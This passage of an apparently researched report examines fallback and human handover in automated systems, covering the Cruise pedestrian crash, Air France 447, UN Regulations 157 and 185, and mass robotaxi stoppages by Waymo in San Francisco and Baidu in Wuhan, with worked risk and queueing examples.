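A fixed rule that a car must never move after hitting a person would have worked in San Francisco and would be easy to test, but it would work badly on a motorway or railway crossing. More flexible rules need estimates of the danger of staying and the danger of moving. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, use numerical limits for several levels of injury to adapt a car's driving to the situation. Their simulated example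 considers both a collision with a jaywalking pedestrian and a rear-end collision with the vehicle behind. The same approach might help a car choose between staying and moving, if it had a realistic estimate of the chance that somebody was underneath.

### What the car would have to know

Koopman argues that the car should move only if the positions of all vulnerable road users, including anyone who might be under it, are unambiguous. To meet this condition, the software needs to keep a record of people the sensors no longer detect. If a pedestrian disappears from tracking close to the car and the car then hits something, the software should treat that pedestrian as possibly underneath until other evidence rules it out.

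Such a rule would cause many false alarms if it applied all the time, because people often disappear behind parked vans. Applying it only in the moments after a detected collision would avoid most of them. On 2 October it would have kept the car still, even though the car had the wrong impact location and the wrong map.

A sensor facing the ground under the car would provide more direct evidence. It would help where a person is completely hidden, but this pedestrian's legs were in view of an existing camera throughout. Better use of that camera, together with the signals from the wheels, might have been enough. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its detection of people beneath a car. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so.

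The car also has to estimate how dangerous its position is, which depends on the speed of approaching traffic, how well other drivers can see the car, and whether an emergency vehicle needs to pass. A map can show whether the car is in an outside lane, and cameras should be able to confirm it. In San Francisco, flexible posts separated the car's lane from a cycle lane, so the car had a visible lane edge to compare with its map.

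Finally, the car's software needs an estimate of how soon a person can help. If the remote link is working and staff usually answer within seconds, a short wait does little harm on most roads. If the link is down, the software has to compare the risk of a much longer wait with the risk of moving based on its own evidence.

A stationary car can also cause harm. When the Cruise car came to rest, one of its tyres was on the pedestrian's leg. Emergency crews used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it still until they could free her.

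## Handing control to a person at short notice: Air France 447 and automated lane keeping

Many machines rely on a person as their fallback. A Level 3 car prompts its driver to take over, and Auto GCAS leaves the flying to the pilot when it detects a fault in itself. The person then has to make sense of a situation the machine could not handle, sometimes within seconds.

On 1 June 2009 the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected over the Atlantic because the aircraft's speed readings no longer agreed. One of the pilots took the controls at once, but the crew stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall. The aircraft fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

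### From the disconnection to the sea

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It measured its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, begins the sequence of causes with ice crystals that briefly blocked these probes.

The crew expected rough air. Around ten minutes before the emergency, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The one in the right seat was flying, and had just briefed the other on the turbulence ahead and why they could not climb much to avoid it. The one in the left seat was monitoring, and had been awake for less than 20 minutes. They turned slightly left, slowed a little and switched on the engine de-icing.

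The times in this table, from BEA, start when the autopilot disconnected.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The right-hand pilot takes the controls and raises the nose. The left speed display drops from about 275 knots to 60 |
| 11 s | The left-hand pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet |
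| 46 s | A continuous stall warning starts. The right-hand pilot applies full power and raises the nose again |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 1 min 32 s | The left-hand pilot takes the controls, and the right-hand pilot takes them back almost immediately |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The speed readings fail again and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
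| About 2 min 12 s | The right-hand pilot lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning |
| 4 min 12 s | Warnings of the approaching surface begin |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the *angle of attack*) is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose until the air flows smoothly over the wing again, since more engine power alone is not enough.

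An A330 normally prevents its pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall. When the speed readings failed, its computers switched from this "normal law" to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The pilots therefore had to take over when their instruments were least reliable and a mistake with the controls could do the most damage. The left-hand pilot noticed the change and said so 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

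### A correct alarm and a failed handover

The aircraft's monitoring correctly detected that its speed readings had become unreliable, and the autopilot stopped using them. In Thierauf and Scheutz's terms for disturbances, the fault was detectable and transient, since the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. It was also easy to survive, because the aircraft had been flying steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and keeping roughly that attitude and the same engine power would have kept it flying at roughly the same speed.

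Lack of time does not explain the failure. The right-hand pilot had the controls immediately, and the left-hand pilot identified what was wrong with the instruments within 11 seconds. The continuous stall warning began 35 seconds later. Just before the warning, the aircraft seemed to be recovering. The left-hand pilot had asked for a descent several times, the nose-up pitch had fallen to about 6 degrees, and the rolling had stopped.

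The BEA reports that all three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, the right-hand pilot only four months before the crash. Yet the investigators concluded that one cause of the accident was the crew's failure to connect the missing airspeed with the procedure for it.

A pilot can log many hours in the cockpit with little practice at flying by hand. In the previous six months the right-hand pilot had flown 368 hours but landed only 16 times, or about once every 23 hours. The autopilot presumably flew most of the time in between. The stall exercise listed for the left-hand pilot was part of training in 1998 for the Airbus A320, a smaller aircraft.

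People who supervise automation also tend to lose track of what it is doing, which researchers call being *out of the loop*. A pilot who flies by hand sees how each movement of the controls changes the aircraft's speed and height, but a supervising pilot has to work this out from the instruments after the alarm. The two copilots had been discussing the weather and adjusting the radar minutes earlier, so they were not inattentive. But they had no recent feel for how the aircraft responded at that height, and the instruments they needed were giving false readings.

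The stall warning made it harder to work out what was happening. It sounded briefly twice in the first seconds, when the speed displays were already erratic, so the pilots may have taken it for another symptom of the same fault. It then sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped when the speed readings became invalid, even though the stall had deepened and the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. When the right-hand pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so anyone judging by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

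The captain returned to the cockpit when the stall was especially hard to recognize. The nose was up and the engines were close to full power, which normally means a climb, and the stall warning had just stopped. He had 2 minutes and 46 seconds before impact, far longer than any driver gets to take over from automated lane keeping, and the crew still did not recover the aircraft.

The Air France 447 accident shows that speed of reaction is a poor measure of a successful handover. It cannot show how often such handovers fail, because there is no crash to investigate when a crew copes with the same fault. The accident also points to a weakness in the design, since the autopilot stopped flying the aircraft at the same moment as it alerted the crew. A system that held the aircraft's attitude and power for about a minute might have kept flying until the false readings ended. This could be dangerous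 if the aircraft really were slowing down or if turbulence upset it, so the system would need other instruments that still worked.

### How Regulation 157 arranges a handover

Makers of cars with automated lane keeping can arrange an overlap during the handover, and the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires one. It covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current version raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

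When the system needs the driver, the handover goes through these stages:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. It also interrupts whatever the driver was watching or playing on the car's own displays.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless something such as an obstacle makes it necessary.
3. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes a signal that the driver can feel.
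4. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
5. The car stops in the safest place it can reach and stays there until a person moves it. The driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a halt at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres, for a total of about 525 metres and 19 seconds. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres and 14 seconds.

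The time a driver gets depends on the kind of event, as Regulation 157 defines it:

| Event | Examples | When the car asks | When it acts without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | The motorway exit on the driver's route | Early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds | At least 10 s after asking |
| Unplanned | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings | As soon as it detects the event | At least 10 s after asking |
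| Severe failure | Loss of power or brakes | As soon as it detects the failure | Immediately, if necessary |
| Imminent collision | A vehicle cuts in | The car does not wait for the driver | Immediately |

For a planned event at 130 km/h, the car must therefore issue the takeover request at least 525 metres before the exit, unless it slows down first. An unplanned event has no such minimum. If a load falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead, the car reaches it in under 3 seconds, before the warning has to become stronger.

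The rules require the system, not the driver, to handle that hazard. It must be able to stop for a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. If braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not prevent a collision, the car performs an *emergency manoeuvre*, braking as hard as it can or steering within its lane. It may cross into another lane only if its sensors can check that the lane is clear. Ignoring any delay, stopping from 130 km/h within 100 metres requires braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, which a good car can manage on a dry road.

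Fog and missing lane markings are more difficult, because the system has to keep driving through the conditions it has just identified as a problem. At 130 km/h, it may have to follow 361 metres of road without visible lines during the 10 seconds it waits for the driver. A sensible designer will therefore set the monitor to signal before the system reaches its true limit, much as AESOP keeps landing areas within a drone's reach while the drone waits for a language model. Slowing down also helps, because at 60 km/h the car travels only about 167 metres in 10 seconds.

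The car must also check that a driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand immediately if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. To count as available, a driver must have met at least two criteria, such as blinking or deliberately moving the head, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds.

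A driver who fell asleep just after meeting both criteria could therefore sleep for 55 seconds, or 2 km at full speed, before the car had to begin its stop. This is acceptable only because the system is still driving. If something goes wrong during those 55 seconds, the car effectively has no human fallback, and its own emergency functions must be able to handle the problem.

The transfer itself is much gentler in automated lane keeping than it was on Air France 447, where the A330 lost its protection against stalling just as the pilots took over. After the driver takes over, the car may reduce its steering assistance gradually, and automatic emergency braking stays on. If the system detects that the driver's steering or braking is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or block that input.

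### A hand on the wheel and a grasp of the road

Under Regulation 157, gripping the wheel during a transition demand switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The car can confirm this if the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or if their head movements are directed mainly at driving. A driver who is holding the wheel can also take over by steering firmly enough, braking or accelerating.

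A driver can be attentive without understanding the situation. Someone who looks up from a film sees the road ahead immediately but may not know that a motorcycle has been in the next lane for the past minute. The sensor can register that glance as attention even if the driver hasn't noticed the motorcycle. By a similar test, the pilots of Air France 447 would have counted as attentive throughout, because they had a hand on the controls and their eyes on the instruments.

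A short calculation shows why this matters more than reaction time. Let h be the chance that the driver responds, e the chance of a crash after a driver takes over, and m the chance of a crash if the car stops by itself. If the car drives safely while it waits, the risk of asking the driver is

h × e + (1 − h) × m.

Asking the driver to take over is safer than stopping automatically whenever a driver who takes over is less likely to crash than a car that stops by itself. This holds whatever share of drivers respond, because the car still stops automatically if the driver doesn't respond. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of drivers respond and that stopping on a motorway leads to a crash 1% of the time. If drivers who take over crash 0.2% of the time, asking reduces the risk from 1% to 0.28%. If they crash 3% of the time because the demand came in the middle of an emergency, asking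 raises the risk to 2.8%.

A test of how quickly drivers touch the wheel measures h, but a designer also needs e. That depends on how people drive in the seconds after they take over and on whether they should have taken over.

Burak Karakaya studied that second issue at the Technical University of Munich in four studies that build on each other, reported in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (2024). In the first, people rated different minimal risk manoeuvres in a video survey. The second tested whether allowing or blocking a driver's intervention reduced the risk of a collision. The third tested whether a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, helped drivers decide what to do. The fourth assessed how well surrounding drivers could cope with the manoeuvres.

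Across the four studies, drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, and this was the main reason they intervened. For example, a driver may decide to steer round an obstacle while the car is braking to a halt behind it. The driver then interrupts a fallback that was working, perhaps without checking the next lane. Karakaya found that measures such as giving drivers information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes could reduce the risk of a collision in certain circumstances.

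These results mean that a car handing over control has to communicate its plan as well as its need for help, because a driver who does not know that the car is about to stop safely may assume that nobody is in control. The survey is the weakest part of the evidence, since what people prefer while watching a video may not match what they would do in traffic, but the finding about interventions does not rest on the survey alone.

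One answer is to lock the driver out during the manoeuvre. Karakaya points out that SAE's J3016 allows designers of Level 4 and 5 systems to do this where it reduces the risk of a crash. Regulation 157 instead lets the driver override the system at any time, with limited exceptions such as an imminent collision. The Cruise crash is an argument for keeping the override, because a person inside who had seen the pedestrian fall could have braked before the car pulled over. On a motorway, where the more likely mistake is to swerve into an occupied lane, a temporary block on steering would be easier to justify than a block on braking.

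J3016 is also less demanding than the UN rules because it lets a Level 3 system leave the whole fallback to the driver, whereas Regulation 157 requires the car to stop if the driver does nothing. Japan requires an automatic stop too, and Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system sold there, has one. With this requirement, a driver's failure to respond is only an inconvenience in most cases, though a bad response is still dangerous.

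### The wider regulation in 2026

UN Regulation No. 185, the wider set of rules on automated driving that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified members of its 1958 agreement on vehicle rules that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The agreement has 62 members, so blocking the regulation would take at least 13 objections by the end of January 2027. That many objections are unlikely, because more than half of the members took part in the June vote and agreed unanimously, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

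The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted to add identical rules to a second agreement, from 1998, under which countries do not have to recognise each other's approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start the process of bringing the rules into national law, but may give written notice that it cannot. American cars may therefore be subject to different rules for some time.

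The new rules divide automated driving features into ADSF-1, which need a "fallback user" who can resume control, and ADSF-2, which do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 car must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If the person doesn't respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

The drafters have not settled every difference between the classes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026), they recommended in April 2026 deleting an explanation of how each class would handle a fallback, because the working group had not fully explored the subject. They left it for the next phase of work.

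Regulation 157 sets fixed figures, such as 4 and 10 seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring of cars in use, and on a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. A related proposal would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026).

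A flexible rule suits handovers in principle, because 10 seconds is generous on an empty road in daylight but short in heavy rain for a driver who has been absorbed in a film. But an inspector can check a 10-second minimum with a stopwatch, while checking a safety case requires judging whether the manufacturer's evidence about drivers is sound. If that evidence measures only how soon drivers touch the wheel, the safety case could provide less protection than the fixed minimum it replaced.

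### Where a person is a suitable fallback

Critics of human fallback argue that its design makes it fail, because the machine hands control to someone who has had little to do for hours, just when conditions are most unusual. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on robots and AI in infrastructure such as power grids, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe how stress and too much information narrow people's attention and make them less able to handle complexity. They recommend full automation where people are physically too slow to act, such as balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds.

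The same paper also contains the main argument for keeping a person involved. An automated system in a situation outside its designers' assumptions may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People can improvise, interpret what they see in context and decide which of several goals matters most. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore want people to set the limits and take charge in a crisis that nobody has planned for. They base their argument on other research and on regulations, not on an experiment of their own, and they accept that neither people nor AI are sufficient alone.

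The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different amounts of time for the handover. A handover is reasonable for a planned event, such as the end of the motorway. The car can issue the request early, repeat it and still stop if the driver is asleep. The situation is normal, so the driver only has to understand the traffic.

A handover also suits conditions that worsen gradually, such as snow, if the monitor signals early. The driver may know that the road ahead is always icy, or may decide to leave at the next exit, which the car might not do. If the monitor waits until the lane markings are no longer visible, the driver has to take over at speed when visibility is poor for both the driver and the car's sensors. It would be safer for the car to slow down before handing over.

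The machine should handle a hazard that is only seconds away, provided its sensors and controls still work. An alert driver at night typically needs two or three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, according to the engineers who investigated the Cruise crash, and a driver who has been reading must first look up. Auto GCAS even takes control from the pilot, who may be unconscious.

People are most useful when the situation is unfamiliar but stable, as when a car has stopped and someone has to recognise that the object in its path is an empty bag. Remote staff who assist robotaxis do this kind of work. They can look again or ask a colleague, and a wrong guess causes no immediate harm.

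Handing over control is hardest when the machine's sensors suddenly fail, as on Air France 447. The machine no longer has reliable data, and the person taking over gets the same bad data along with a list of alarms. A car should usually slow down and stop using whatever sensors remain, and Regulation 157 allows it to begin immediately after a severe failure. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers have to provide a simpler way to keep it steady while the crew works out what has failed. They also have to give the crew a reading that does not depend on the broken sensor. The A330's stall warning went silent whenever its speed readings became invalid, so during the deepest part of the stall the captain had no alarm to explain why the aircraft was falling with its nose up and its engines near full power.

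## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

A small remote team can serve a large robotaxi fleet because few cars normally need help at the same time. But in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, many robotaxis stopped at once.

### How a car asks for confirmation

A person can help a robotaxi remotely in two ways. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. In *remote assistance*, the person gives information or advice while the car drives itself. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one robotaxi company told US lawmakers its remote operators only advise and do not "control, steer, or drive".

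Waymo's cars may ask for this kind of advice at traffic lights that have lost power. Waymo (2026) described the procedure in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services in the state:

1. The car recognises that the lights are off and treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns.
2. If it is unsure, it asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed.
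3. It waits at the junction until someone answers.
4. It then drives through by itself.

Waymo introduced these confirmations early on as an extra precaution, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They make sense for a single car, because a short wait does little harm and entering a junction wrongly could cause a crash. But if the answer is delayed, the car has no other way to proceed.

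### The blackout of 20 December

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that videos showed Waymo cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. The times below come from Waymo's filing and from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also includes the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

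| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
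| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of robotaxi problems |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

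The 1,593 figure is the number of stops, not cars, though some accounts of the blackout confused the two. It averages about two stops for each car in the area. Waymo says the total also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. The company has not published how long the stops lasted, so the total does not distinguish a two-minute wait from an hour-long blockage. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo at first treated even the total as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for it.

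The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures too low because its staff were busy with the emergency.

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

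Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the timeline, because the cars handled dark signals for about five hours before the requests piled up, and Waymo could have suspended the service during that time. Waymo told the city that it had let trips continue so riders would reach their destinations, and that the power company had underestimated how long the outage would last.

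The CPUC has not yet made findings on these events. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports, although the questions about the blackout arose in the same proceeding.

### A queue that grows faster than staff can answer

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 people answer confirmation requests and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 80 requests a minute. If cars send 60 a minute, hardly any car waits long. If they send 200 a minute, the queue grows by 120 requests every minute.

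After an hour, the cars have sent 12,000 requests, the staff have answered 4,800, and 7,200 are still waiting. Even if no more arrive, the last car waits 90 minutes. With r requests a minute and c answers a minute, a request sent t minutes after the surge begins has to wait

t × (r − c) / c = 1.5t minutes.

A car that sends a request 10 minutes into the surge therefore waits 15 minutes for an answer. By the time anyone notices that answers are slow, the queue may already take a long time to clear.

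| Change to the example | Requests waiting after an hour | Wait for the last one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | 90 minutes |
| 40 extra staff from the start | 2,400 | 15 minutes |
| 60 extra staff who arrive after 20 minutes | 2,400 | 12 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| 60% fewer requests | None, if they arrive evenly | No wait |

Halving the number of requests shortens the last car's wait as much as doubling the staff does, and leaves half as many cars standing in the road.

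A waiting car doesn't send a second request, so the queue can't be longer than the number of cars, and a queue of 7,200 would need a much larger fleet than Waymo had. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is about 43 cars per operator. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the operators work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Tandon and colleagues describe a team of 70 as available "at any time", while KQED describes 70 as the number employed, which would mean fewer on each shift.

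If all 70 were on duty and took 30 seconds per answer, they could answer 140 requests a minute. Even if all 829 cars in the blackout area had sent a request at once, the last would have waited about six minutes. The 40-minute delays therefore need another explanation, such as fewer staff on duty, much slower answers, or cars that someone had to move in person. The ambulance was stuck behind a car that had to be moved this way, and 27 minutes after their first call, dispatchers were still asking when a field team would arrive.

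Waymo in effect had three queues that evening, for confirmations, the hotline and crews in the street, and each could make the others longer. A car waiting for a confirmation blocked traffic, someone called the hotline about it, and a crew sent to move it had to get through the same traffic.

Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. For example, if staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting.

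A fallback that is sound for one car can therefore fail for a fleet. The rule "wait for confirmation" depends on the wait being short. A 90-minute wait is 180 times as long as the 30 seconds in the example, but the benefit of having a person check the junction is the same. A better rule would take the length of the queue into account. Once answers took more than a few minutes, cars that had not yet reached a dark junction could turn off and park, rather than stop at the junction and ask.

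### The night the Baidu cars stopped in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began to stop in the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that this began at 8:57 p.m. Police called the incident a "system failure" the next day, and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters (2026).

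Some cars stopped on expressways. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries. Singh recounts in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the doors could still be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police.

Some passengers got help much sooner than others. One pressed the emergency button after waiting 10 minutes for staff, when the car's screen had indicated about five at most. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let the passenger leave, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The emergency button and the phone in the back brought no effective help, and traffic police eventually rescued the passenger, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).

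The cause is still not established. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, although a limited service had resumed in some outer districts in August. Two unofficial explanations conflict:

- The ifeng commentary blames a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's central computers, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping on the spot.
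- An unnamed source blamed Baidu engineers who had ordered the cars to stop in order to collect data, according to Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, a Vietnamese report that puts the number of cars at about 200.

The agent's mention of a network fault fits the first explanation, but the agent may have known no more than the passenger. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so if about 100 stopped, any explanation has to account for the rest. They may have been parked, or the fault may have reached only part of the fleet.

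In June, Chinese officials finished a draft national standard that would require a car to handle the situation safely by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would address a lost connection but would not prevent a mistaken order to stop, because a car can receive such an order only if its connection is working. To guard against mistaken orders, a company could limit how many cars one command can reach and have the cars leave the traffic lane before they stop.

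The Chinese authorities stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars and asked local governments to review their own safety monitoring before any cause had been published, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

### One outside event or one shared fault

In San Francisco, many working cars encountered the same outside event, whereas every published explanation for the Wuhan stoppage involves a fault or command in a system the cars shared.

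| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | About five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests | None reported |
| Condition of the cars | Able to drive, and most drove on after a stop | Unable to move |
| Where they stopped | Mostly where they met a problem, such as a dark junction | Wherever they happened to be, including expressways |
| What could have prevented it | Suspending service early, or needing fewer confirmations | Keeping one fault or command from reaching many cars |

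An outside event usually affects one area, and a company can keep its cars out of that area, but a shared fault can affect cars anywhere and may disable the connection the company would use to send them instructions.

A regulator who looks only at breakdowns per car can miss this danger. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car breaks down once every 100 days on average. If the breakdowns are unrelated, about ten cars stop on a typical day, and five crews that need an hour per car can clear them in two hours. If the only breakdowns instead come from a shared fault that stops all 1,000 cars at once every 100 days, each car is just as reliable, but the same crews need 200 hours, or more than eight days, to clear them.

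Cars can also share a software mistake that doesn't stop them. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered the same active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. They were presumably running the same software, so the second and third cars were likely to repeat any error the first one made. The next day a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them.

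California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. The new ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

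The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo is still working on the remedy, so the suspension is the interim safeguard, much as keeping cars off flood-prone roads was earlier in the year. The other recall concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

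### Asking less often and adding staff

Since the blackout, Waymo has made its cars less dependent on confirmations. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. An alert also warns the company when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so staff can act before the queue is long. Based on the queue example, both changes should help.

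The weakness is that each confirmation was a safety check. Waymo says that its cars crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident, but that record is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 2,300. Remote staff confirmed an unknown number of the crossings, so the record does not show how safely the cars cross alone. The change also applies only to blackouts. After an earthquake, cars might send thousands of questions about rubble or damaged roads, and marking the region as blacked out would not resolve them.

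Waymo has also improved its ability to add staff during a major incident, but at the March hearing its representative could not say how many people the company had hired to do this. According to the county transport authority, SFCTA, the company also declined to say when it would have more capacity. Extra staff help only if they start soon. In the example, 60 people who arrive after 20 minutes stop the queue from growing, but every later request still waits 12 minutes.

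City politicians objected to relying on staff in the Philippines, but Waymo's product director said the staff's location had made no difference. Distance can be an advantage, since people on another continent don't lose power in a San Francisco blackout. The connection to the cars is a more serious limit, because a disaster could cut it no matter how many staff were available.

San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and exercises to test them. Such a plan could cover all three queues. It would be most convincing if the company had to show how long its cars would wait in a surge, which can't be determined from headcount alone.

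### Letting police and firefighters move the cars

Emergency crews already move stopped cars themselves. Waymo knew of two such cases during the blackout, and its own roadside teams or tow trucks retrieved another 62 cars. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars. In March 2026, according to Tandon and colleagues, responders in Austin, Texas, steered a robotaxi out of the way when it was blocking an ambulance headed to a mass shooting.

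The usual procedure for moving a stopped car is slow. San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff cannot move the car, the company may release control to the crew. During the blackout, a Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, and a dispatcher who phoned about it was still on hold 10 minutes after the first call.

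California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes and give responders access to a manual override.

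An order to leave works best before the cars are stuck. In San Francisco, the city sent two messages asking companies to avoid the area of the fire. The first went out 11 minutes before the dispatcher phoned about the car in the way. A car boxed in by traffic, or one with a fault like those in Wuhan, cannot obey such an order. A manual override still works in some of these cases, but it takes a firefighter away from the emergency. The head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance". An override that any responder can use quickly also needs protection against thieves.

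### Driving a stopped car from a distance

Remote driving could free a stopped car without sending anyone to it, but the connection may fail while the car is moving. The connection depends on mobile-phone masts and on how busy the network is, which the robotaxi company does not control.

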